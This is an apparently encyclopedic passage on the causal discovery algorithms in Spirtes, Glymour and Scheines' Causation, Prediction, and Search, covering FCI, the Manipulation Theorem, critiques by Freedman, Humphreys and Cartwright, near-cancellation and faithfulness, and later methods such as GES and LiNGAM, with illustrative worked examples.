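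Three independences hold in the population. Income is independent of parents' habits, and each of them is independent of cancer given smoking. FCI deletes the three corresponding edges. The set that separated income from parents' habits was empty, so it excludes smoking, and the first rule gives

Income o→ Smoking ←o Parents' habits

The set that separated income from cancer does contain smoking, so the second rule gives Smoking → Lung cancer.

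A hidden gene cannot explain the last arrow. If one caused both smoking and cancer, smoking would be a collider on the path from income through smoking and the gene to cancer, so income and cancer would be dependent given smoking. They would also be dependent given smoking if cancer caused smoking. Their observed independence given smoking rules out both possibilities. The circles beside income and parents' habits mean that each may share a hidden cause with smoking, but that does not affect the conclusion.

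If smoking were harmless and the gene produced the whole association, income would be independent of cancer without conditioning on other variables. FCI would then put an arrowhead at the smoking end of the edge between smoking and cancer, which shows that smoking does not cause cancer. If we also measured asbestos exposure, a cause of cancer unrelated to smoking, the edge would become Smoking ↔ Lung cancer.

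In the hardest case, which many epidemiologists would expect, smoking causes cancer and a hidden gene affects both. Income and cancer are then dependent whether or not we condition on smoking, so FCI keeps an edge between them and leaves a circle at each end of the edge between smoking and cancer. FCI can therefore prove causation here only when smoking and cancer have no hidden common cause. It infers that there is none from a test that finds no dependence, and a small sample can easily miss a weak dependence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines advise researchers designing a study to measure possible causes of the suspected cause, as well as the steps between it and its effect.

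### From the 1993 output to partial ancestral graphs

The 1993 algorithm returned a partially oriented inducing path graph. An inducing path is one that no set of measured variables can block. Each edge of an inducing path graph stands for at least one such path, and an arrowhead at A means that one of them enters A. Later versions of FCI return a partial ancestral graph (PAG). Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues explain in *Automated Search for Causal Relations* that the marks in a PAG describe ancestry instead. On an edge between A and B, a plain end at A means that A causes B, and an arrowhead at A means that it does not.

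The difference matters when A causes B and a hidden variable also causes both. The underlying inducing path graph then contains A ↔ B, while the ancestral graph contains A → B. An arrow from A to B in the 1993 output therefore rules out a hidden variable that acts directly on both, but an arrow in a PAG does not always do so.

In 1995, Spirtes, Christopher Meek and Thomas Richardson extended FCI to selection bias in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*. Selection bias arises when the variables under study affect who enters the sample. For example, if two unrelated diseases each bring people to hospital, they will be associated among hospital patients, because admission is a collider. The extension changes how the algorithm's output is read, and the conclusions are generally weaker. A plain end at A on an edge between A and B now means only that A causes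 B or influences selection.

FCI's original rules do not find everything that the independences determine, a question the book left open. In a conference paper, *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, the philosopher Jiji Zhang reported that they find every arrowhead that the independences determine but miss some of the plain ends, which show that one variable is a cause of another. Zhang added six rules, three of which matter only under selection bias. Zhang (2008), in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, proved that the enlarged set recovers every feature of the causal structure that the independences determine. Newer algorithms still use these rules, including one in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) that finds the edges differently.

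Zhang's proof assumes perfect knowledge of the independences. Claassen and Heskes observed in *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2012) that, with real samples, FCI has trouble with large models and researchers often regard its output as unreliable.

### The Manipulation Theorem

Once the causal graph is known, the Manipulation Theorem from chapter 3 gives the effect of an intervention. A manipulation changes how a chosen variable is determined and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The theorem starts from the Markov factorization, in which each variable contributes one factor. It replaces the manipulated variable's factor with the one that the policy imposes, and keeps the rest:

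P_man(V) = P_man(X | new parents of X) × product of P(each other variable | its parents)

The book's example is a ban on smoking in a population where drinking causes smoking and both cause cancer. The book gives no figures, so the following are invented. Forty percent of people drink. Sixty percent of drinkers and 20 percent of non-drinkers smoke. Among non-smokers, the risk of cancer is 0.03 for drinkers and 0.01 for non-drinkers.

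A fully effective ban replaces the factor P(smoking | drinking) with a probability of 1 for not smoking. It leaves the amount of drinking unchanged, so the risk of cancer after the ban is

0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.018

The risk is lower among people who already don't smoke. They make up 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the population, and only a quarter of them drink, so their risk is 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.015. Using this figure to forecast the risk under the ban would give a result a sixth too low, because the ban would turn many drinkers into non-smokers.

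The theorem follows from the Markov condition, so it needs no further assumption about probability, but it does require a correct description of the policy. A ban removes the arrow from drinking to smoking, while a campaign that only makes smoking less common leaves it in place. The theorem also fails for reversible mechanisms. A car's engine normally turns the wheels, for example, but the wheels turn the engine when the car rolls downhill. The theorem can also mislead when one unit's outcome depends on the treatment of others. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines cite a study in which occupants of smaller cars died more often. Opponents of a plan to shrink America's cars used the study to predict more deaths, but the danger of a small car depends partly on the size of the other cars on the road.

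### Predicting from a partly known graph

Chapter 7 covers prediction when the data determine only part of the graph. If causal sufficiency holds, one can apply the Manipulation Theorem to every graph in the pattern and check whether the predictions agree. For example, the pattern X – Y – Z includes X → Y → Z, in which forcing a value on X changes Y, and X ← Y ← Z, in which it doesn't, so the answer is "don't know". The pattern U – X → Y ← Z leaves the direction between U and X open, but both of its graphs give the same prediction for Y when a value is forced on X.

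Without causal sufficiency, there are infinitely many candidate graphs, since one can always add hidden variables. The book's Prediction Algorithm therefore works from FCI's output. It tries orderings of the variables that this output permits. For each one, it factors their joint distribution into conditional probabilities and checks whether every factor except the manipulated variable's would stay the same under the manipulation in all the candidate graphs. If so, it substitutes the new factor for that variable, as in the Manipulation Theorem. If no ordering works, it returns "unknown".

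In the four-variable smoking example, the algorithm predicts that a smoking ban would give everyone the cancer rate of today's non-smokers. If a gene affects both smoking and cancer, the algorithm can still make a prediction as long as the gene has been measured. But it can never predict Y from a manipulation of X if the edge between them has a circle at X. In one of the book's examples, a gene is hidden but the investigator has measured tar deposits in the lungs and another cause of those deposits. The algorithm can then establish that smoking causes cancer, but it cannot calculate by how much.

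The statisticians Mosteller and Tukey had denied that one could ever predict the effects of policies from uncontrolled observations. The book's examples show that such prediction is sometimes possible, given the Markov and faithfulness conditions. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) defines the task so that a method should return "not possible" when the data and assumptions do not determine an answer. The 1993 algorithm sometimes returns this answer even when a prediction is possible in principle. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2019) later gave completeness results for prediction from a PAG.

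Spirtes and colleagues made such predictions from a survey of 10,318 Wisconsin high-school seniors. Using FCI's output, they predicted that 57 percent of students would plan to attend college if all parents gave high encouragement, and 6 percent if all gave low encouragement. With PC's output, the predictions were 48 and 10 percent. They call the estimates close, although the difference between high and low encouragement is 51 percentage points with FCI and 39 with PC. When they repeated the FCI analysis on ten resampled data sets, eight gave the same result and two gave no prediction.

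They also report a partial experimental check. From data on a 2002 online course, FCI produced a graph in which printing out the text lowered final grades, because students who printed it completed fewer interactive exercises. In 2003 the teachers told students about this finding and advised them to do the exercises. The advice largely worked, and FCI's graph for the new class had the form expected after such an intervention. This supports the model, but the comparison was between classes from different years, not randomized groups.

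### Potential outcomes and the do-calculus

The statistician Donald Rubin had already developed another framework for reasoning about interventions. In it, each person has a potential outcome for every treatment, which is the result they would have if they received it. We observe only the outcome of the treatment a person received, so we have to infer the rest from other people's outcomes.

In one of Rubin's examples, pupils take a pre-test, and their scores determine which of two reading programmes they follow. To estimate the average result if everyone took the first programme, Rubin averages the final scores of its pupils at each pre-test level, then weights each average by the share of all pupils at that level. The calculation for the smoking ban has the same form, with drinkers and non-drinkers in place of the pre-test levels. Spirtes and colleagues derive Rubin's estimate from their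 theory, along with Pratt and Schlaifer's rule that the observed relation between treatment and outcome holds under intervention if treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. In a causal graph, it is enough that the outcome does not cause the treatment and the two have no common cause.

Rubin's framework assumes the necessary independence, while the book's methods are meant to infer from data whether it holds. Potential outcomes can also express questions that the Manipulation Theorem does not address, such as how many heart attacks there would have been among people who did not drink red wine if they had drunk it. As Spirtes explains, the fact that these people did not drink it shows that they may differ from the rest of the population. A prediction for the whole population may therefore be wrong for them.

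In 1995, two years after the book appeared, Judea Pearl published the do-calculus. Pearl writes P(cancer | do(no smoking)) for what the book calls a manipulated probability. The do-calculus has three rules for when one may ignore an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or ignore an intervention. Each rule requires a d-separation test on a graph from which certain arrows have been removed.

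The do-calculus normally starts from a known graph, which may include hidden variables. With that knowledge, it can predict an effect when the book's algorithm returns "unknown". Suppose a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer, but we know that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the gene does not directly affect tar. We can then use Pearl's rules to estimate the effect of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer, and combine the two. FCI's output leaves open whether smoking also affects cancer by another route, so it does not justify this calculation.

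In *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Boeken and Mooij (2026) extend both lines of work to systems that change continuously and randomly over time, including systems with feedback. They prove the three rules of do-calculus for these systems and show how FCI applies to them, assuming that one can test whether whole time courses are independent.

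### Two comparisons with regression

Chapter 8 of the book applies these ideas to the use of multiple regression to find the causes of an outcome. Regression measures each candidate's association with the outcome while holding all the other candidates fixed. Holding a collider fixed can create an association where there is no influence. Spirtes and colleagues simulated twenty samples of 5,000 cases from a graph in which one candidate was an effect of the outcome. In every sample, regression identified that candidate as an influence, while PC identified exactly the two direct causes.

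Their first example with real data is the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a composite of several tests. They had scores for 6,224 people on the composite and on seven tests, only three of which (arithmetical reasoning, numerical operations and word knowledge) were components of it. Regression gave all seven tests significant coefficients. Given only the information that the composite did not cause the other scores, PC connected the composite to exactly the three components.

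The result could be checked against the composite's known components. The researchers had been wrongly told that all seven tests were components and first learned otherwise from the SGS algorithm, so they could not have steered the search towards the right answer. But the composite is calculated from its components, which makes them easier to find than causes in nature.

The second example concerns Spartina, a salt-marsh grass. For a 1979 dissertation, Linthurst collected 45 samples from nine sites in a North Carolina estuary and measured 14 properties that might affect the weight of the grass. A regression textbook by Rawlings later used the data as its main application, with these results:

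| Method | Properties selected |
|---|---|
| Regression on all 14 properties | Potassium, copper |
| Two stepwise regressions | Acidity (pH), magnesium, calcium, copper |
| Regression on one property at a time | pH, buffer acidity, calcium, zinc, ammonium |
| PC and FCI | pH |

PC connected only pH to the weight of the grass at significance levels of 5, 10 and 20 percent. Neither algorithm could rule out a hidden common cause of pH and weight. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines argue against such a cause on the same grounds as in the smoking example. If there were one, other properties related to pH should be associated with weight given pH, and they appeared not to be.

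Linthurst had also grown the grass in a greenhouse at three levels of pH and four of salinity, with and without aeration. Growth varied with pH at every level of salinity, but it varied with salinity only at pH 6. In the wild samples, pH was almost always below 5 or above 7, where salinity had little effect in the greenhouse. The experiment therefore supports PC's answer at the pH levels common in the wild samples, but not near pH 6.

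The experiment was only a partial check because it varied just two of the 14 properties, pH and salinity, and so could not show whether the other twelve had any influence. The sample was also small. With 45 cases and one variable held fixed, Fisher's z at the 5 percent level treats any partial correlation below about 0.3 as zero, so PC could have missed a moderate influence.

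## Reception in statistics, philosophy and computer science since 1993

Critics of *Causation, Prediction, and Search* asked whether its algorithms had ever found causes in real data, and whether its assumptions could support conclusions from a finite sample. The best-known critique is *The Grand Leap*, a 1996 review by the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman, which also appears in Freedman's *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*. Humphreys and Freedman found the algorithms computationally impressive but wrote that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines "have no real success stories to report".

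### The case against the book's evidence

Humphreys and Freedman point out in their review that the causal Markov condition is a mathematical condition on graphs plus the assumption that arrows represent causes, so the theory assumes causation instead of proving it. This is true, but the book states the assumption openly, and any method that reaches causal conclusions needs a causal premise. It matters more whether the premises hold for real data.

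The reviewers thought the book's evidence was thin. The data for the ALARM network came from a simulation: "The hospitals and patients exist only in the minds of the computer programmers." The book's smoking graphs are hypothetical, and when Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines discuss the actual evidence on smoking, they review the literature without running an algorithm. The reviewers also complained that when an algorithm is applied to a published study, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines count it as a success whether the result reproduces the original finding or contradicts it.

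Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, contrasts this approach with that of epidemiologists, who collected data on twins to test Ronald Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and disease. Freedman judged that the figures on heart disease and total mortality made Fisher's explanation untenable, although the numbers for lung cancer were still small.

### The education and fertility data

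The most detailed dispute over a real example concerns a sample of 1,766 American women aged 35 to 44 who had all married and had at least one child. In 1980 the sociologist Ronald Rindfuss and two colleagues used these data to ask whether education delays motherhood or early motherhood cuts education short. They concluded that education affects age at first birth and that the reverse effect is trivial. Their model also included nine background variables, such as race, religion, region and whether the woman had smoked before age 16.

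Spirtes and colleagues reported that PC "directly finds" a model much like this one, given the prior information that education and age at first birth do not cause the background variables. Their diagram left out the connections among the background variables, as they told readers. Freedman ran their program, TETRAD, and published the whole graph, in which race and religion cause the region where a woman grew up. Region has only two values, South and elsewhere, but the program's linear model adds a normally distributed error that can take any value. The model is therefore arithmetically impossible, and Humphreys and Freedman called it "a minor disaster".

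Freedman also found that the book's authors had reversed some signs when they entered the data. As a result, a regression on the variables PC had selected implied that women who smoked before 16 had their first child 2.1 years later than other women, other things being equal. With the correct data, the estimate was 0.9 years earlier. The algorithm did not cause the error, but the authors had not commented on the implausible result.

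The arrow from religion to region probably reflects a hidden common cause, such as where Catholic immigrants settled. Freedman ran the program on the assumption that there were no such causes, believing that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had done the same. He found the output uninformative without that assumption. He also gave the program less information about time order than they had. The example therefore undermines the book's claim of success with PC more than it undermines FCI.

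### Replies and further cases

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines answered in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997). Korb and Wallace's *In search of the philosopher's stone* (1997) also disputed the review. Freedman and Humphreys were not persuaded by either response, and maintained in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999) that the theorems have no implications for samples of realistic size and that the book's examples indicate failure.

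In the same year Glymour listed five successes, including the studies of the Armed Forces Qualification Test and Spartina grass. The other three were new:

- From data on American colleges, Druzdzel and Glymour predicted in 1993 that admitting students with higher test scores would reduce dropout. Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarship formula, and scores rose while dropout fell.
- Swedish physicists used the program to work out which readings from a miscalibrated satellite instrument they could trust. Recalibration then halved the discrepancy from theory.
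- A simplified version of PC identified the minerals in 191 rock samples about as well as a human expert who spent some 12 hours on the task.

The college example had no comparison group, so something else may have reduced dropout. The rock samples are a better check because their composition was known. But minerals are ingredients of a rock, which are easier to find than the causes of social behaviour.

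The test-score example also became somewhat less convincing. Freedman found, contrary to the book's report, that two of the seven tests had no significant coefficient in the regression and two others had negative coefficients, which would be odd for components of an overall score. Ordinary regression thus pointed to the same three tests as PC. Glymour likewise wrote in 1999 that regression had excluded two of the seven.

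### Near-cancellation and sample size

Freedman's statistical objection, which drew on work by the epidemiologist James Robins, was that near-cancellation can mislead the algorithms even when faithfulness holds.

Suppose X raises Y and Y raises Z, each with strength 0.5, while X also lowers Z directly with strength 0.24. If all three variables have a variance of 1, the correlation of X with Z is

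0.5 × 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.01

This population is faithful to its graph, but at the 5 percent significance level, even a 50 percent chance of detecting the correlation requires about (1.96/0.01)², or 38,400, cases. With 1,000 cases, PC would delete the edge between X and Z about 94 percent of the time. It would then mark Y as a collider and return X → Y ← Z. A researcher who trusted this graph would predict that changing Y has no effect on Z, when each one-unit increase in Y raises Z by half a unit.

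A larger sample would correct this mistake, but if the direct effect were −0.249, the correlation would be 0.001 and the researcher would need 3.8 million cases. For any sample size, there are effect strengths that cancel closely enough to mislead the algorithm. PC is therefore pointwise consistent under faithfulness, but not uniformly consistent.

Freedman applied this reasoning to a criticism made in the book. The sociologists Timberlake and Williams had used a regression on 72 countries to argue that foreign investment leads governments to exclude citizens from politics. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines objected that investment and exclusion were not significantly correlated. The sample correlation was −0.175, with a standard error of about 0.12. The sociologists' model violates faithfulness if the true correlation is exactly zero, but not if it is −0.175 or even 0.00001, and the sample cannot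 show which value is right.

Hidden causes make the problem worse. In a graph that Freedman credits to Robins, an unmeasured variable U raises X, Y and Z, X lowers Z, and Y has no effect on Z. With invented strengths of 0.5 for each effect of U and −0.19 for the effect of X on Z, and with all variances again equal to 1, Y and Z have a correlation of 0.20, but the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is only about 0.01. A researcher who knows that X came before Y, assumes faithfulness and mistakes 0.01 for zero will conclude that Y causes Z and that no hidden variable contributes to their association, when in fact U produces all of it.

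In 2003 Scheines and Spirtes, with Robins and the statistician Larry Wasserman, proved that this difficulty is general. If unmeasured common causes are possible, faithfulness permits pointwise consistent tests for causal effects but no uniformly consistent ones. The proof covers every kind of test, so a better algorithm cannot avoid the problem under the same assumptions.

Robins and Wasserman had made a related argument in 1999 using Bayesian probability, which assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it with the data. They showed that the book's large-sample results depend on giving a substantial prior probability to there being no hidden common cause. If that probability is very small relative to the sample size, as they thought reasonable in most observational studies, the data cannot rule out hidden causes.

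In a comment that Freedman reproduces, Judea Pearl suggested studying the system repeatedly under slightly different conditions. A change in one influence usually upsets an accidental cancellation. In the first example, if the effect of X on Y rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the correlation of X with Z would rise to 0.06, large enough to detect half the time with about 1,070 cases.

### Strong faithfulness

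Another remedy is a stronger assumption, strong faithfulness, which Jiji Zhang and Spirtes proposed in 2003. It requires every partial correlation to exceed some minimum size λ unless the graph forces it to be zero. This excludes near-cancellation and restores uniform consistency. Kalisch and Bühlmann's proof for PC relies on a version of this condition.

But strong faithfulness often fails. In 2013 Caroline Uhler, Garvesh Raskutti, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu found that violations can fill a large part of the space of possible coefficients, especially in large or dense graphs, whereas the exact cancellations in Theorem 3.2 have measure zero.

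A simple calculation shows one reason. Suppose a linear model has errors of variance 1, and each coefficient is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. An edge with a strength below λ always leaves some partial correlation below λ, and so violates the condition. In a graph with 46 edges, the number in ALARM, the chance of at least one such edge is

1 − (1 − λ)^46

This is over 99 percent for λ = 0.1, roughly the smallest correlation that is significant with 400 cases. It is still 37 percent for λ = 0.01, which corresponds to about 38,400 cases. Near-cancellations add further violations and have many chances to occur, since ten variables have 11,520 correlations and partial correlations. The book's linear ALARM simulations used strengths between 0.1 and 0.9, which left out the weakest edges.

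Spirtes and Zhang proposed a less demanding condition in 2014. It applies only to edges within triangles of connected variables, and requires that the correlation between two variables not be too small relative to the strength of the edge joining them. The condition therefore allows weak edges, but may rule out a direct effect of −0.24 that leaves a correlation of 0.01. Spirtes and Zhang proved that under this condition, uniformly consistent estimates of causal effects are possible in linear models with normal errors and no hidden common causes. But researchers still have to assume that large effects do not nearly cancel.

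### Cartwright and the released prisoners

Cartwright's 1989 objection about the experiment on released prisoners was part of a wider criticism of the preference for explanations in which causal effects do not cancel each other out. She argued that a general preference for fewer causal connections cannot replace evidence on whether unemployment causes crime.

Glymour gave a Bayesian reply. A smooth prior gives zero probability to exact cancellation, so the explanation with two opposing effects becomes less probable as the estimates approach perfect cancellation. Suppose that under this explanation, the net effect on rearrests could be anything from −20 to +20 percentage points with equal probability. The chance of a net effect within one point of zero is then 5 percent. If the payments have no effect, that chance is 100 percent. Someone who starts out undecided and learns that the net effect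 is in this range should become 95 percent confident that the payments do nothing.

That conclusion depends on the initial probability given to the no-effect hypothesis. Someone who shares Cartwright's view that nature is complex might set it at 1 percent, and the same evidence would then raise it only to 17 percent. Robins and Wasserman identified the same dependence in the case of hidden causes.

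Glymour's better argument is that the groups in a social experiment almost always differ in some unintended way. If we always expected such differences to hide an effect, no experiment could show that a treatment does nothing. But Cartwright also had a practical point, since the project had not collected data on whether the prisoners were employed, which would have helped to settle the question.

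Glymour also defended simple models by arguing that it would be a triumph to find the main causes of a social phenomenon, even while missing the small ones. This defence works for weak influences but not for near-cancellation, in which the missing influence may be strong.

### Cartwright's factory and the Markov condition

Cartwright also attacked the causal Markov condition, using an imaginary factory whose process for making a chemical succeeds on 80 percent of days. The factory emits a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical, and only then. When the factory operates, the probability of getting both is therefore 0.8. But if the factory is their only common cause and neither causes the other, the Markov condition requires that probability to be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Cartwright stipulates that the process is genuinely random, so describing the factory in more detail would not remove the dependence.

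Glymour answered that the factory does not exist, and that one could "refute" relativity in the same way by imagining something that travels faster than light. He challenged readers to build a real violation out of hammers and nails, batteries and wires or household chemicals, using a system without feedback and taking every cause into account. This is a reasonable defence of the condition as a working rule, since an engineer at a real factory would look for whatever differed on the days the process failed, but it does not show that such a difference must exist.

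In 1999, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward tried to give the causal Markov condition a firmer justification. They considered two variables, X and Y, that do not cause each other but remain correlated given the direct causes of X. They argued that the remaining variation in X must come from influences that act on X alone, each of which works like a small intervention on X. If Y varies with X, then intervening on X changes Y, so X causes Y, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires modularity, the principle that one can alter the mechanism behind one variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others.

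Cartwright replied in 2002 that modularity is not a general feature of causal systems, and that the Markov condition would not follow from it anyway. In the factory, a single chance event produces both the chemical and the pollutant, so there is no separate influence on the chemical to act as an intervention. Hausman and Woodward's argument therefore works best for systems in which each variable has its own independent source of variation, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had already proved the Markov condition for such systems in their book.

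Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, return to the question of meaning that Humphreys and Freedman raised. They examine how different disciplines use the word "cause" and criticize the premise that computational techniques can reveal "true" causality.

### Later algorithms and software

MIT Press published the second edition in 2000, with a new introduction and a survey of advances and applications since 1993. By then, computer scientists were developing alternatives to PC's long sequence of independence tests.

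Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which David Maxwell Chickering published in 2002, gives each graph a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. It starts with no edges, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way. Like PC, it returns a pattern, which is correct in large enough samples if the distribution is faithful and no common causes are missing.

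Unlike PC, GES does not permanently delete an edge after one test, but near-cancellation can still cause it to make errors. A common score subtracts ½ ln N for each additional coefficient, where N is the number of cases. In the first example above, with 1,000 cases, the edge between X and Z improves the fit by about 0.05, while the penalty is 3.45. The score is therefore higher with the same false collider that PC infers.

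In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues presented LiNGAM, a method for linear systems whose errors are not normally distributed. It can determine the direction of an arrow between only two variables, which PC and GES cannot do. Suppose X and an independent error E each equal −1 or +1 with equal probability, and Y = X + E. If we predict Y from X, the leftover part is E, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2. The leftover part then depends on Y, because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but −1 or +1 when Y is 0. The arrow must therefore be X → Y, since only that direction leaves an independent error.

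LiNGAM can recover the whole causal graph without assuming faithfulness. The original version does assume that there are no unmeasured common causes, and it cannot determine the directions of edges if the errors are normal.

PC and FCI remain in use alongside these methods. A package for the R programming language, R-universe's *Tools for Causal Discovery on Observational Data* (2026), offers versions of PC, GES and FCI that take account of the time order of the variables. Using the time order can prevent some absurd results. For example, when Freedman ran TETRAD on the fertility data with the covariances printed in the book, the output made smoking before age 16 a cause of growing up in a broken home.

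Comparisons between algorithms still rely heavily on simulated data, and in 2021 Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed that such comparisons can be misleading. In many simulations each variable combines the effects of its causes with new noise, so variances tend to increase from cause to effect. For example, if Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, and X and each noise term have variance 1, then X, Y and Z have variances 1, 2 and 3, and sorting them by variance recovers their causal order. Some newer algorithms had done well partly because of this pattern, and they did much worse once the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance. Rescaling does not affect PC with Fisher's z, because it leaves correlations unchanged.
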